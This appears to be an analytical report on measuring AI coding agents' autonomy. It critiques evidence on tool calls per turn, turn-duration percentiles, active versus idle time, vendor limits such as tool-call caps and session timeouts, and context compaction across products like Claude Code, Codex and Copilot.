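The staff study measured an increase by a factor of 2.16. If this is the product of separate factors for tasks, users, tools and models, there is one equation with four unknowns. Each factor could be about 1.21, or the change in tasks could account for the whole increase. Better models could also have shortened runs while harder tasks lengthened them by a factor of more than 2.16. These explanations all fit the data equally well. The 200,000 transcripts make the two averages precise, but more transcripts from the same two months would not help separate the factors.

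By August, Anthropic's staff had newer models, a changed mix of work and six more months of practice. Researchers usually separate such effects with a comparison group that one of the changes did not reach, but the study has no group of employees who kept the February model or the February version of Claude Code. Anthropic's staff also have early access to its newest tools, and its researchers say that their findings likely don't generalize to other organizations, so the size of the rise may be particular to the company.

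An experiment could separate some of the causes. If a company gave randomly chosen employees an older model for a week, with the same harness version and their usual work, the difference in tool calls per turn would measure the effect of the model. Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed would measure the effect of the harness.

Anthropic's published report gives only a single average of 10 actions per prompt for October 2025 to April 2026. During that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Anthropic already has a regression that compares sessions with the same kind of work, task value, occupation and model family across those seven months. The same method could show whether comparable sessions contained more actions per prompt in April 2026 than in October 2025.

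## How long an agent works before it stops

Published counts of tool calls per turn cover at most two dates. Running time is better documented, because Anthropic's February 2026 study tracked it in Claude Code from September 2025 to February 2026. The researchers found that the longest turns nearly doubled in length in about three months, and concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

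### The February 2026 study

The researchers measured turn duration across all interactive Claude Code sessions, which excludes scripted runs with no user present. Turn duration is the clock time until Claude finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user.

The study's second source, a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, contains no whole turns, so every duration result comes from a single coding product, Claude Code. A Claude model rated the API calls for risk and autonomy and judged the difficulty of people's goals in Claude Code. Turn durations are probably the study's most reliable numbers because they come from the timing of events and require no model judgment.

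The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th also held roughly steady. The 99.9th percentile, however, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. It declined somewhat after mid-January and was about 42 minutes when the study was written.

They suggest two reasons for the decline. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, which brought in people with different habits. People also came back from the holidays and may have swapped open-ended hobby projects for more tightly defined work.

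The researchers describe the series as the net result of several factors. Harder tasks lengthen turns, while faster models and subagents that share the work shorten them. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 produces text 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary setting. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of text generation, Fast Mode would cut it to 18 minutes, and the agent would do the same work with the same permissions.

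Anthropic's June 2026 report on expertise is the closest thing to an update, but it mainly measures actions per prompt and who makes the decisions. The best evidence on turn length after February therefore comes from outside the company.

### What a 99.9th percentile can show

A 99.9th percentile turn duration of 45 minutes for a given week means that one in every 1,000 turns that week lasted longer than 45 minutes. Someone who sends 50 messages a day would see such a turn about once every 20 days.

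The researchers look at the longest turns because they include the most ambitious uses. The 45-minute figure doesn't show how much longer some of these turns last, or whether they come from users in general or from a small group who run agents all day. It also depends heavily on who is using the product.

Suppose 0.2% of experienced users' turns and 0.02% of newcomers' turns last more than 45 minutes. If each group accounts for half of all turns, the share above 45 minutes is 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 0.02% = 0.11%. That is more than one in 1,000, so the 99.9th percentile is above 45 minutes.

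If newcomers make up three quarters of turns, the share of turns longer than 45 minutes becomes 0.25 × 0.2% + 0.75 × 0.02% = 0.065%, which is less than one in 1,000. The 99.9th percentile therefore drops below 45 minutes, although nobody has changed their behavior. This happens once newcomers account for more than about 56% of turns.

A doubling of the user base can produce exactly this shift. If a product has 50 experienced users and 50 newcomers, and 100 more newcomers arrive, newcomers are 150 of its 200 users. (Experienced users probably send more messages each, so their share of turns would fall by less than this.)

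How far the percentile falls depends on how quickly turns become rarer as they get longer. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th of 94 minutes for Claude Code. Turns ten times as rare were about 3.5 times as long. At that rate, the change in the example would lower the 99.9th percentile from about 47 minutes to about 36. This is a bigger drop than Anthropic reported, so growth in the user base could account for the entire reported drop.

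The same reasoning applies to the earlier rise. Claude Code was also gaining users quickly during the autumn, and inexperienced users should have pulled the percentile down. It rose anyway, so long turns probably became more common among existing users by more than the published curve shows. Anthropic could settle this by charting a fixed group of accounts, since it already sorts users by how many sessions they have had.

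### Turn durations in other data

*SWE-chat* provides a check using Claude Code logs that Anthropic did not select. Among its open-source developers, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, the 90th percentile was under a minute and a half, and the 99.9th was 55 minutes. As in Anthropic's data, most turns were short and very few were long. The 55-minute figure may mean that the longest turns grew again after February, or it may reflect a different set of developers.

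The 43 developers whose logs Zhu and colleagues collected had a similar median turn length, 38.3 seconds, and a mean of 4.3 minutes. Very long turns were much more common among them, with a 99th percentile of 43.9 minutes. Only about one turn in 1,000 lasted that long among Claude Code users generally. These developers build and test computer systems for research, so they probably start more slow jobs than most.

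Anthropic and SyFI, the University of Washington group behind TraceLab, also time turns differently. SyFI measures from the user's message to the agent's last response before the next user-started request, including time spent waiting for tools. If the user sends a message while the agent is working and the agent goes on to respond, that message ends the current turn and starts a new one. An hour of work that a developer steers every ten minutes therefore counts as about six turns. Anthropic measures until Claude stops, so it could count the same hour as one turn.

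Liu and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot turns have a median length of 63.4 seconds, a 90th percentile of 392 seconds and a mean of 396 seconds. The mean is therefore longer than about 90% of turns.

Those figures set a minimum for the average length of the longest turns. Half of all turns last at most 63.4 seconds, the next quarter at most 163 seconds, and the next 15% at most 392 seconds. Together these 90% of turns contribute at most 131 seconds to the mean. The longest 10% must contribute the other 265 seconds, so they average at least 2,650 seconds, or 44 minutes, and take up at least two thirds of all turn time. Agents were unlikely to be busy throughout these turns, since the 90th percentile is only 21 tool calls. They probably spent much of the time waiting for slow commands or absent users.

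Zed's *Agent Metrics* (2026) compares agents using weekly statistics from Zed, a code editor that can run agents made by other companies. It measures turn time from the start of a request to the completed response. The November 2, 2026 update covers 15 agents and more than 6.4 million turns. Copilot had the shortest median of the ten most-used agents, 33.9 seconds, just over half its median in Microsoft's own editors in June. The two medians come from different users and months, and probably from different models.

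Zed treats these as response times and makes no claim about autonomy. It notes that outside agents such as Codex do not reliably report which model they are running, so a short median could mean a fast model or small tasks. Zed's own agent does record the model. In the week of March 29, 2026, its median was 54.5 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in the low 30s with GPT-5.4, in the same editor and harness, so the model alone may make a substantial difference.

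Jellyfish Research reports the longest tail, with turns reaching 94 minutes at the 99.9th percentile in data through late April 2026. Its numbers come from Claude Code telemetry that client companies collect. It counts in whole minutes and adds one to the difference between start and end, so its median of one minute is the lowest possible value. Its durations also include time when the agent was idle.

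| Users and product | Period | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all interactive use | September 2025 to February 2026 | about 45 s | – | – | under 25 to over 45 min | – |
| Claude Code, open-source developers | 2026, to September | about 20 s | under 1.5 min | – | 55 min | – |
| Claude Code, Jellyfish's client companies | to April 2026 | 1 min | – | 27 min | 94 min | – |
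| Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers | September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 s | 6.4 min | 44 min | – | 4.3 min |
| Copilot in Microsoft's editors | June 2026 | 63 s | 6.5 min | – | – | 6.6 min |
| Copilot in Zed | October 2026 | 34 s | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Zed's own agent | week of March 29, 2026 | 55 s | 7.1 min | – | – | – |

The medians all fall between 20 seconds and about a minute. The tails differ far more, and the claims about autonomy are based on them.

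Jellyfish also found that the top 0.1% of turns by length averaged 0.404 commits each, against 0.020 for turns below the 90th percentile, and concludes that long-running agents are more productive. But the long turns lasted at least 94 minutes, while the short ones mostly lasted a few minutes or less. The long turns produced about 20 times as many commits but probably ran for much more than 20 times as long, which would mean fewer commits per minute. The mix of work hardly changed with length, with new features making up 22% to 25% of pull requests in every group.

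The finding on supervision also needs careful interpretation. The company calls supervision low when the person is active for no more than 30% of the time, which was true of 83% of the longest turns but only 9% of those below the 90th percentile. Part of this gap arises because the measure depends on how long the agent works. Five minutes of human activity is half of a ten-minute stretch of work but about 5% of a 94-minute one, so the same amount of activity counts as low supervision only in the longer stretch.

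### Smooth growth across model releases

Claude Code's longest turns grew steadily longer. Anthropic reasons that if autonomy depended only on what models can do, the 99.9th percentile of turn length should have jumped each time a better model came out, so other things must have contributed. It suggests that heavy users came to trust the tool, that people gave it more ambitious tasks and that the product itself improved.

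A new model could cause a gradual rise in long turns, because people do not all switch to it on launch day. Suppose a new model makes long turns twice as common, users move to it evenly over six weeks, and nothing else changes. The share of long turns across the product then rises evenly for six weeks, with no jump. The published curve is also a seven-day average, which spreads any sudden change over a week.

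The window also contains few releases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at its start and Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, with only the small Haiku 4.5 between them. Two or three launches are limited evidence that launches have no effect.

Later data do show longer runs around new model releases. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, a newsletter's reading of the same chart, describes a rebound in the longest turns with the release of Opus 4.6 in February. In the Jellyfish data, the 99.9th percentile stayed around 70 to 100 minutes for Opus 4.6 but climbed above 150 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.7, during early adoption. Anthropic's argument implies that such a jump should appear if capability matters.

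However, the Opus 4.7 figure settled near 90 minutes by late April, back inside the older model's range. The first people to switch to a new model are probably keen users with big projects, and with few turns in the early data, a handful of very long runs can move a 99.9th percentile a long way. So the spike may reflect the early adopters more than the model. Jellyfish's researchers think that users explore each new model and gradually learn how long they can let it run. If they are right, trust and capability are hard to treat as rival explanations, because a better model gives people a reason to trust it more.

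Durations can also change with no new release and no known change in how people delegate. Between the weeks of March 8 and March 29, 2026, the 90th percentile for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Zed's own agent rose from 294 to 425 seconds, an increase of more than 40%, while the median rose by 15%. Zed could not say whether the cause was busy servers, changes in how the model handled long contexts or something else. Over the same weeks, the 90th percentile for Opus 4.6 rose from 362 to 435 seconds. A slowdown on Anthropic's side would explain both increases. Because durations can rise this much in three weeks with the model unchanged, it is risky to attribute a near doubling over three months to growing trust.

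*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, provides better support for Anthropic's conclusion. It compared OpenAI staff, users at other organizations and individuals on personal plans, all of whom used OpenAI's Codex. It measured the total time each person's agents ran per day, leaving out gaps of more than 30 minutes. For the 99th percentile of users, that total grew by nearly 88% among OpenAI staff from April 7 to mid-June 2026. Over the study period, it grew by about 50% among individuals and 25% among users at other organizations.

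Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone drove adoption, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. Use differs widely between groups, so something about the setting matters. Trust may not be the main factor, since OpenAI's staff have no limits on how much they use the tools, and the daily total also grows when someone runs several agents at once. Still, the modest version of Anthropic's claim, that capability is not the only cause, seems right. Neither study shows how much of the growth is due to trust.

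### The case for unused autonomy

Anthropic also concludes, more boldly, that if the longest turns kept growing between releases, existing models must have been able to run that long before people let them. It calls this a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

In data from Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

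That is good news for the staff, but it does not show an overhang. Anthropic released better models during those months, and better models succeed more often and need less help. Ability and independence would then have grown together, leaving no ability unused. A Claude model also labeled which tasks were hard and which succeeded, so a change in how staff described their work could affect both labels.

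The growth between releases is stronger evidence, because a model that runs for 45 minutes in December could presumably have done so in November. But it shows only that the model could keep going, since an agent that retries a broken command for half an hour also produces a long turn. To conclude that models can handle more autonomy, we would need to know that people accept the work from the longer runs, and turn duration does not measure that.

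Short turns are also weak evidence that anyone is holding a model back, because most messages may not need a long run. If a developer asks what a function does, the answer takes 20 seconds no matter how capable the model is or how much the developer trusts it.

METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the estimate was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turns was about 42 minutes. The time horizon measures how long people take and turn length measures how long the agent runs, so these figures don't show that people let the model use only about a seventh of what it can do.

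But the five hours measure how difficult the task is, while the 42 minutes measure how long the agent ran. An agent can finish five hours of human work in much less time. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge this and add in a footnote that they "do not attempt to reason across these metrics". Yet in the main text they say the two measures together suggest that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The measures are too different to support that conclusion.

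A rough conversion is possible. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports a language model's estimates of how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each task in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. Dividing five hours by those factors gives 23 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes. The 42 minutes fall inside that range, so the apparent sevenfold gap could be real or could disappear after conversion.

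The conversion is crude, because seven people is a small sample and the time a person spends on a task is not the agent's running time. It still shows that the units matter more than anything else in the comparison. *SWE-chat* compares its 55-minute turns with a newer METR figure of 12 hours. Dividing 12 hours by 13 also gives about 55 minutes. The match is a coincidence, but it shows how easily the gap can close. Jellyfish Research treats the time horizon as running time and predicts from METR's trend that agents will run for as long as four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. METR's trend alone cannot support a forecast of running time.

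A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, and those failures have no consequences in the test. A developer who has to repair the damage may sensibly delegate much smaller tasks, and that caution would look like unused autonomy in the data.

A company could test the overhang directly by collecting jobs that people had split over several turns and giving each one whole to the same model. Reviewers would then compare the two sets of results without knowing which was which. If the unsupervised work was as good, the extra human messages were unnecessary, and the model could have run longer without them.

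Evidence from ordinary use so far, however, suggests that people are not holding the model back. The median turn lasted 20 seconds, and in *SWE-chat*, users corrected Claude Code, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, according to a language model that labeled the replies, although some of those corrections only supplied information that the user had left out of the original request.

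## Clock time and active work

A turn's clock time is all the time before control returns to the user, including time when the agent does nothing. At any moment, the model is generating text or tool requests, a tool is executing, the harness is waiting for someone to approve an action, or the agent is waiting for the user to answer a question or send another message. Only the first two count as active time.

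Call these four amounts M, T, A and U, and let O be the time during which the model and a tool run at once. Then:

clock time = M + T − O + A + U

active share = (M + T − O) / clock time

Subtracting O avoids counting the same time twice. The correction is usually small. In the Copilot data, Liu and colleagues found that 97% of tool batches overlapped with a model call, but the overlap made up only 7.7% of total tool time because it mostly involved quick lookups.

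Suppose a developer asks for a change and leaves the room. The agent generates for 9 minutes, waits 45 minutes for permission to run the tests, and then runs them for 6 minutes. The run lasts 60 minutes, of which 15, or 25%, are active. Under auto-approve, the same run would have taken 15 minutes, even though the developer would have given the agent more authority.

### Time at a permission prompt

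Whether those 45 minutes appear as work depends on which record an analyst reads. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the telemetry reference for Claude Code, describes several, including "spans", timed records of a single operation that can contain smaller spans.

| Claude Code record | What it times | Minutes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Span for the turn | Clock time of the whole turn | 60 |
| Span for the test command | Permission wait and execution | 51 |
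| Smaller span for the wait | Permission wait only | 45 |
| Smaller span for execution | Execution only | 6 |
| Event for the tool result | Execution only | 6 |
| Active time counter, agent's part | Generation and tool execution | about 15 |

An employer could therefore truthfully report that the test command took either 51 minutes or 6 minutes. The spans come from optional tracing that is still in beta, and without it, analysts have to infer the wait from gaps between events. The span for a model call also includes any retries, so time lost to an overloaded server counts as model time.

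Codex seems to offer less detail in its standard metrics. Amazon Web Services lists the usage metrics that Codex version 0.139.0 emits, which include the duration of each turn, the duration of tool calls, and a count of approval prompts with the decisions people made. The count doesn't show how long the agent waited at those prompts.

Log files on developers' computers have a similar gap. For Claude Code, Zhu and colleagues had to calculate tool time from the request to the result. This method would count the 45-minute wait in the example as tool time and make the run look 100% active.

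Codex's logs also record execution time, so the researchers could compare it with the time from request to result. About 253,000 Codex tool calls took a total of 418 hours from request to result, and nearly a fifth of that time fell outside execution. For the tool that starts shell commands, the share was about two thirds. The researchers suspect that waiting for approval explains much of the gap, although starting the shell and passing back the result also take time. Half of the calls had a gap of 0.13 seconds or less, so a small number of long waits probably account for most of the total.

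Anthropic's February study stops the clock when Claude asks a question, but its main text does not specify whether a permission prompt counts as one. If it does not, a prompt left unanswered over lunch could have produced one of the longest turns in the data. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these waits could substantially affect the 99.9th percentile. In that case, switching to auto-approve would also have shortened some measured turns by removing the wait.

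### Why sessions last so long

Liu and colleagues divided the clock time of Copilot sessions into model time, tool time and the user's idle time between turns. The breakdown has no category for approval prompts. About 94% of sessions had more than one turn. In those sessions, the median share of clock time was 80.1% for the user's idle time, 13.7% for the model and 2.0% for tools. These are separate medians, so they do not add up to 100%. At roughly those proportions, an hour-long session contains about nine minutes of agent work.

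Session length mostly measures how long people take to come back. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the average session lasted 8.2 hours, but the agent worked for only about 40 minutes of it. Human pauses made up 92.3% of all session time. Capping each pause at one hour reduced the average session to 1.8 hours and the human share to 64.3%, with no change in the agents' work.

A few sessions that people left open for days account for most of this idle time. The median session in those logs had one request and no pause between turns.

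Comparing session lengths across products is risky for the same reason. *CacheWise* measured Claude Code sessions in a university lab from the first model call to the last and found a median of 36 minutes, compared with 4.2 minutes for Copilot. The lab's researchers may have given their agent bigger tasks or taken longer breaks.

Even the length of a typical break is uncertain. Liu and colleagues report a median user idle time of 25 minutes between turns, but a median of only 2.9 minutes between the last model call of one turn and the first of the next, which should include the user's pause. A 4.2-minute session that is 80% idle has about 3.4 minutes of idle time, which fits the shorter figure better. The 25-minute median may come from a different set of sessions.

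Some researchers exclude pauses longer than a set limit. OpenAI's study of Codex use, for instance, left out gaps of more than 30 minutes. That rule would remove the 45-minute wait in the example but keep a 29-minute one. It could also remove real tool time if the logs record nothing while a long build runs.

### A few slow commands

Turn duration leaves out the pauses between turns, but the make-up of a turn changes as turns get longer. Zhu and colleagues report these times per turn for Claude Code and Codex together:

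| | Median | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model time | 28.8 s | 1.7 min | 13.6 min |
| Tool time | 0.3 s | 2.5 min | 34.4 min |

Generation takes up almost all of an ordinary turn, while waiting for tools probably takes up most of the longest turns. The latter is uncertain because the researchers calculated each percentile separately, so the 99th-percentile figures may come from different turns. Over all turns, tools took 59.8% of the time and the model took 41.0%, with a small overlap.

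Calls longer than one minute made up 4% of tool calls and 85% of total tool time. For Claude Code the figures were 4.9% of calls and 92% of the time, and for Codex 3.1% and 61%. Part of the difference may come from the timing method, since Claude Code's tool times can include time spent waiting for approval or for an answer to a question the agent asked through its question tool.

Copilot's tool times are just as skewed. The median call took 166 milliseconds, but the mean was 16.7 seconds. Builds averaged 78 seconds and terminal commands 68 seconds, although most finished much faster. The published percentiles imply that the slowest 1% of calls took at least 46% of all tool time and averaged about 13 minutes or more.

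Many of the slow calls require little or no decision-making by the model. Codex spent three quarters of its tool time on the tool that sends input to a running command, which it often uses just to wait for that command to finish. *CacheWise* gives examples of single tool calls that range from 49 milliseconds for listing a folder to more than a minute, though each took one request from the model.

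The claim that agents are working autonomously for longer is based on the longest turns, where slow commands are likely to add the most minutes. Anthropic's published curve does not separate model time from tool time, so some of its growth could reflect people asking Claude to run slower builds and tests.

### Faster models and slower builds

A faster model has the opposite effect. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a setting that speeds up output by as much as 2.5 times without changing a model's capability. The setting is available for Claude Opus 5.5 and in preview for two earlier Opus models.

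The reduction depends on how much of the run is generation. At 2.5 times the speed, generation takes 40% of its former time, so the run shortens by 60% of the original generation time. In the example, generation falls from 9 minutes to 3.6, and active time falls from 15 minutes to 9.6. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the model takes about 41% of the time in the average turn, so the saving would be at most about 25%.

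The actual saving would be somewhat smaller, because fast mode speeds up the output but not the wait before it begins. Zhu and colleagues estimate that wait at about three seconds per model call in Codex. If Claude's wait were similar, it would add nearly half a minute to a turn of nine model calls, whatever the output speed.

Slow builds and tests lengthen a run without adding any decisions, and so do commands that only wait. For example, an agent watching a software release can run a command that sleeps for half an hour and then checks the status, so a single tool call adds all of that time to the turn.

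Users sometimes interrupt slow runs. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code, a Claude model classified 17% as happening because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Interrupting a slow run also shortens its recorded duration, so speed affects durations in ways that are hard to correct for.

### Alternatives to minutes

Analysts could replace clock time with active time, tool calls, tokens or an estimate of how long the task would take a person. The table shows clock time and active time for the example run under different conditions, with the same task and result in every row.

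| Condition | Clock time | Active time |
|---|---|---|
| Someone approves the tests at once | 15 min | 15 min |
| The prompt waits 45 minutes for an answer | 60 min | 15 min |
| Output is 2.5 times as fast, with immediate approval | 9.6 min | 9.6 min |
| The tests take an hour, with immediate approval | 69 min | 69 min |

Active time excludes time spent waiting on an unanswered prompt, but it still depends on how fast the model and the tests run. A sleeping command counts as an executing tool, so a run that is mostly sleep can be almost 100% active. Counting only model time would exclude sleep and builds, but the measure would still vary with the model's speed.

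Model time also includes overhead such as context compaction, which took a median of 22% of total time in the Copilot turns where it occurred. A longer history or a smaller context window could therefore add active minutes without adding any work on the task.

The number of tool calls would be the same in all four rows, which is an advantage over minutes. But the count depends on how a product divides the work into calls, and it doesn't measure reasoning. A model that thinks for ten minutes before making one edit gets the same count as one that makes the edit immediately.

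Token counts, which measure the short pieces of text that models read and write, do include that reasoning and do not depend on speed. But the total is misleading because the harness resends the history with every model call. In Copilot's median turn, the model read about 228,000 tokens, nearly all of them repeated from earlier calls, and wrote about 1,900.

Total token counts make long turns look larger than they are because each call rereads the history. Suppose the first call reads 20,000 tokens and each call adds 1,800 to the history, which is about the average growth in Zhu and colleagues' logs. Ten calls then read 281,000 tokens in total, and twenty calls read 742,000, or 2.6 times as many.

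Counting only output tokens avoids this problem, provided that everyone counts the same ones. Copilot's figures leave out reasoning tokens, while the logs of Zhu and colleagues include them. In Codex, reasoning made up about 41% of output, so the choice can change the result a lot. Counting output tokens also gives more weight to longer output. A long file of routine code takes thousands of tokens, while the command that releases the code to customers may take only a few dozen.

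Estimated human time is the closest measure of task size because it does not depend on the model's speed, the tools or how a product splits its calls. METR's time horizon uses this unit. In a test, researchers can time skilled people on the same task, but in everyday use someone has to estimate the time. The language model's estimates for METR's own staff are difficult to check because nobody did the same work without AI.

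The estimate also needs a rule about waiting and evidence that the agent finished the task. If tests take an hour to run, a person would have to wait for them too, and it is not obvious whether that hour should count. Evidence of completion matters because an agent that gives up halfway through a five-hour task has not done five hours of work.

The estimate does not account for supervision. The estimate for a five-hour task is five hours whether a developer approves forty separate steps or sets the agent to auto-approve and leaves it unattended.

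## Product limits that set how long a run can last

All of these measures depend on when a run ended, and a run can end before the agent finishes. Harnesses limit a run's steps, running time and spending. Vendors limit how much customers can use a model in a given period, and the context window limits how much history the model can read. Between 2024 and 2026, vendors raised, removed or replaced several of these limits, which can change recorded run lengths even if models and users stay the same.

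### Caps on tool calls

Cursor has the clearest history of such a cap. An early notice, which a user copied into the forum thread *Get rid of agent limit*, said the agent stopped after 10 tool calls because it was still an experimental feature. The notice is undated but probably from late 2024. Cursor then raised the cap to 25.

A developer who reached the cap could tell the agent to continue. In *Why are there so many tool calls now?*, a user described hitting the 25-call cap twice during one request. The agent read one file twice and then edited it a line at a time, using one call per edit. An agent that made the same edits with one script would have stayed far below the cap.

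On June 16, 2025, Cursor moved its Pro plan from a monthly number of requests to a monthly amount of computing. According to Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*, the company also removed all limits on tool calls per request. But in the thread *Increase the 25 tool calls limit*, a Cursor employee said the new Pro limit was 200 calls and was still 25 for Team plans and older Pro subscriptions. By November 2026, Cursor's documentation set no limit on tool calls during a task.

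Pricing probably explains much of this change. Under the old plan, Cursor charged per request, and a post quoted in *5th July 2025* (Willison, 2025) explains that the hardest requests had come to cost an order of magnitude more. A cap of 25 calls limited that cost, and a user who reached it could spend another request on 25 more. Under the new plan, the employee explained, more tool calls use up more of the customer's monthly allowance. Cursor then had less reason to stop long runs, whether or not anyone trusted the agent more.

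A cap on tool calls per turn can greatly lower the measured average. If a job takes 60 calls and the cap is 25, a user who types "continue" twice produces turns of 25, 25 and 10 calls, an average of 20. Without the cap, the same job is a single turn of 60 calls, three times that average.

Claude Code has no comparable cap in ordinary use. Anthropic's *CLI reference* lists two optional limits, one on round trips to the model and one on dollars spent, and both apply only to scripted runs.

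### Limits on time and money

According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a session can last at most 59 minutes, and no setting can extend it. The September 2025 version of GitHub's *Customizing the development environment for Copilot coding agent* gave the same maximum, which was still in place in June 2026. Sessions in this product therefore could not run any longer during those nine months, however much the models improved.

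Newer cloud machines allow longer runs. The cloud hosting company Vercel lets one run last up to 24 hours on its Pro and Enterprise plans, and can save the machine's state when the run stops so that a later run can continue from it (Vercel, 2026). GitHub's cloud sandboxes, which were in preview in 2026, also save a stopped session and restore its files and unfinished work when the user resumes it. A job can therefore continue after a session reaches its time limit. A two-day job then appears as several shorter runs unless an analyst joins them.

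Without a time limit, a run can be long even when the agent is doing nothing useful. In *Hard stop for long-running cloud agents*, a Cursor user reported that an automation got stuck waiting for a response and ran all weekend. Such a run would be among the longest in almost any dataset.

Prices also affect how much work people put into one run. In July 2025, GitHub (2025) began charging one "premium request" per cloud agent session, however many files the agent changed, although the computing minutes still varied. By June 2026, the charge depended on the number of tokens, so customers had less incentive to put as much work as possible into one session. If sessions became shorter after the change, the price could be the reason.

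GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) introduced an optional cap that users can set on an agent's spending in one session, including the cost of subagents and context compaction. In an interactive session, the user can raise the cap and the agent continues from where it stopped, but a scripted run ends when it reaches the cap. The same cap can therefore appear in logs as either a pause or a permanent stop.

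An employer's spending limits can also stop a run. If a company routes Claude Code through its own gateway and sets spending limits there, a developer who reaches a limit sees the period it covers and when it resets (Anthropic, 2026).

Rate limits, which restrict how many requests a customer or system can make in a given time, can lengthen some runs and cut others short. GitHub's *EU - Copilot Coding Agent failing to start some jobs* describes an incident on April 2, 2026, in which an internal rate limit suspended all cloud agent work for an hour. Some new jobs timed out, and others resumed afterward. The incident affected roughly 40% of the jobs in a five-hour period.

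In the Copilot data from June 2026, Liu and colleagues found that about 6.4% of sessions switched models between turns, mostly after errors or rate limits. If a rate limit stops a turn and the work continues on another model, the log can show two short turns instead of one long one.

A timeout on a single command has a smaller effect, because the harness stops only that command and the agent continues. At the 95th percentile, failed terminal commands in the Copilot data took 48 times as long as successful ones. Commands that hang until they time out would produce this pattern, but so would long builds that fail near the end.

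| Product | Date | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | probably late 2024 | 10 tool calls, later 25 |
| Cursor, Team and older Pro plans | mid-2025 | 25 tool calls, then another request |
| Cursor, new Pro plan | mid-2025 | 200 tool calls, or none (Cursor's statements conflict) |
| Cursor | November 2026 | No limit on tool calls |
| GitHub cloud agent | September 2025 and June 2026 | 59 minutes per session |
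| Copilot command-line tool | July 2026 | Optional spending cap per session |
| Claude Code, scripted runs | 2026 | Optional caps on round trips and dollars |

### Limits that agent builders choose

Companies that build their own agents often set much tighter limits. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) report a survey of people who build agents, conducted from July 28 to October 29, 2025. Of the 306 valid responses, 86 concerned agents in production or pilot use, and 60 of those 86 respondents answered a question about steps. Of these 60, 68% reported that their agent takes at most 10 steps before a human intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than 5.

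The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, which said they limited steps on purpose. Their reasons included hard problems, agents' unpredictable plans and the time long runs take. Reliability was their main concern, and they gave up some capability to get it.

In 16 of the 20 cases, the builders had fixed the main sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works independently only within each of these subtasks. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automated checks.

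A step limit is a direct decision about how much an agent may do alone, while the length of a Claude Code turn also depends on what the user asked. The survey's 10 steps therefore can't be compared with Claude Code's average of about 10 actions per prompt. Most of the surveyed agents take at most 10 steps before a human intervenes, but Claude Code's average includes runs of more than 100 actions.

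The survey's 68% figure comes from 60 answers, which would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even in a random sample. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited respondents through events, an online course and professional networks. The answers are builders' own reports, with no logs to check them against.

The survey also covers late 2025, before the 2026 models came out, so the limits may have loosened since. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence of how builders work, and advise against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

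### How a run outlasts the context window

The history grows with each model call, so the context window would limit every long run if harnesses did nothing about it. This is the most visible limit in Codex usage logs.

Context compaction lets a run continue past the context window limit. The harness tracks how much of the window the history fills. When the history passes a threshold, the harness makes a separate model call to summarize it, replaces the old history with the summary, and continues the loop. Control does not return to the user, so the turn goes on.

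The threshold for compaction varies. In the Copilot data, the median compaction started when the history filled 66% of the context window, and compactions clustered near 50%, 65%, 80% and 100%. Liu and colleagues think thresholds differ between models, but they also found several trigger points for a single model.

Compaction removes most of the history. In Copilot, the median compaction cut the prompt by 72.8%, and the middle half cut it by 58% to 81%. Claude Code replaces the conversation with a structured summary, reloads most of what it loads at startup, and rereads up to five files. An instruction that the user typed early in the conversation remains only if the summary includes it. The agent may also have to repeat searches whose results the summary left out, which adds tool calls but no new work.

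Compaction lets a run continue past the point where its context window would otherwise fill, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, the first call reads 20,000, and each call adds 1,800. Without compaction, the window would be full after 100 calls. If the harness instead compacts the history at 66%, or 132,000 tokens, the first compaction comes after about 62 calls and leaves about 36,000 tokens. The history then reaches the threshold again after about 53 more calls. At this rate, a run of 300 calls needs five compactions, and further compactions would let it continue.

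Only 7.8% of Copilot sessions contained a compaction, but those sessions accounted for 44.2% of all tokens, 37.1% of model calls and 38.9% of tool calls. These shares cover the whole sessions, and the compactions themselves used far less. With an overall average of 57 tool calls per session in the dataset, this works out to about 290 tool calls per session with a compaction and about 38 per session without one. Most sessions that compacted did so once, but one compacted 40 times.

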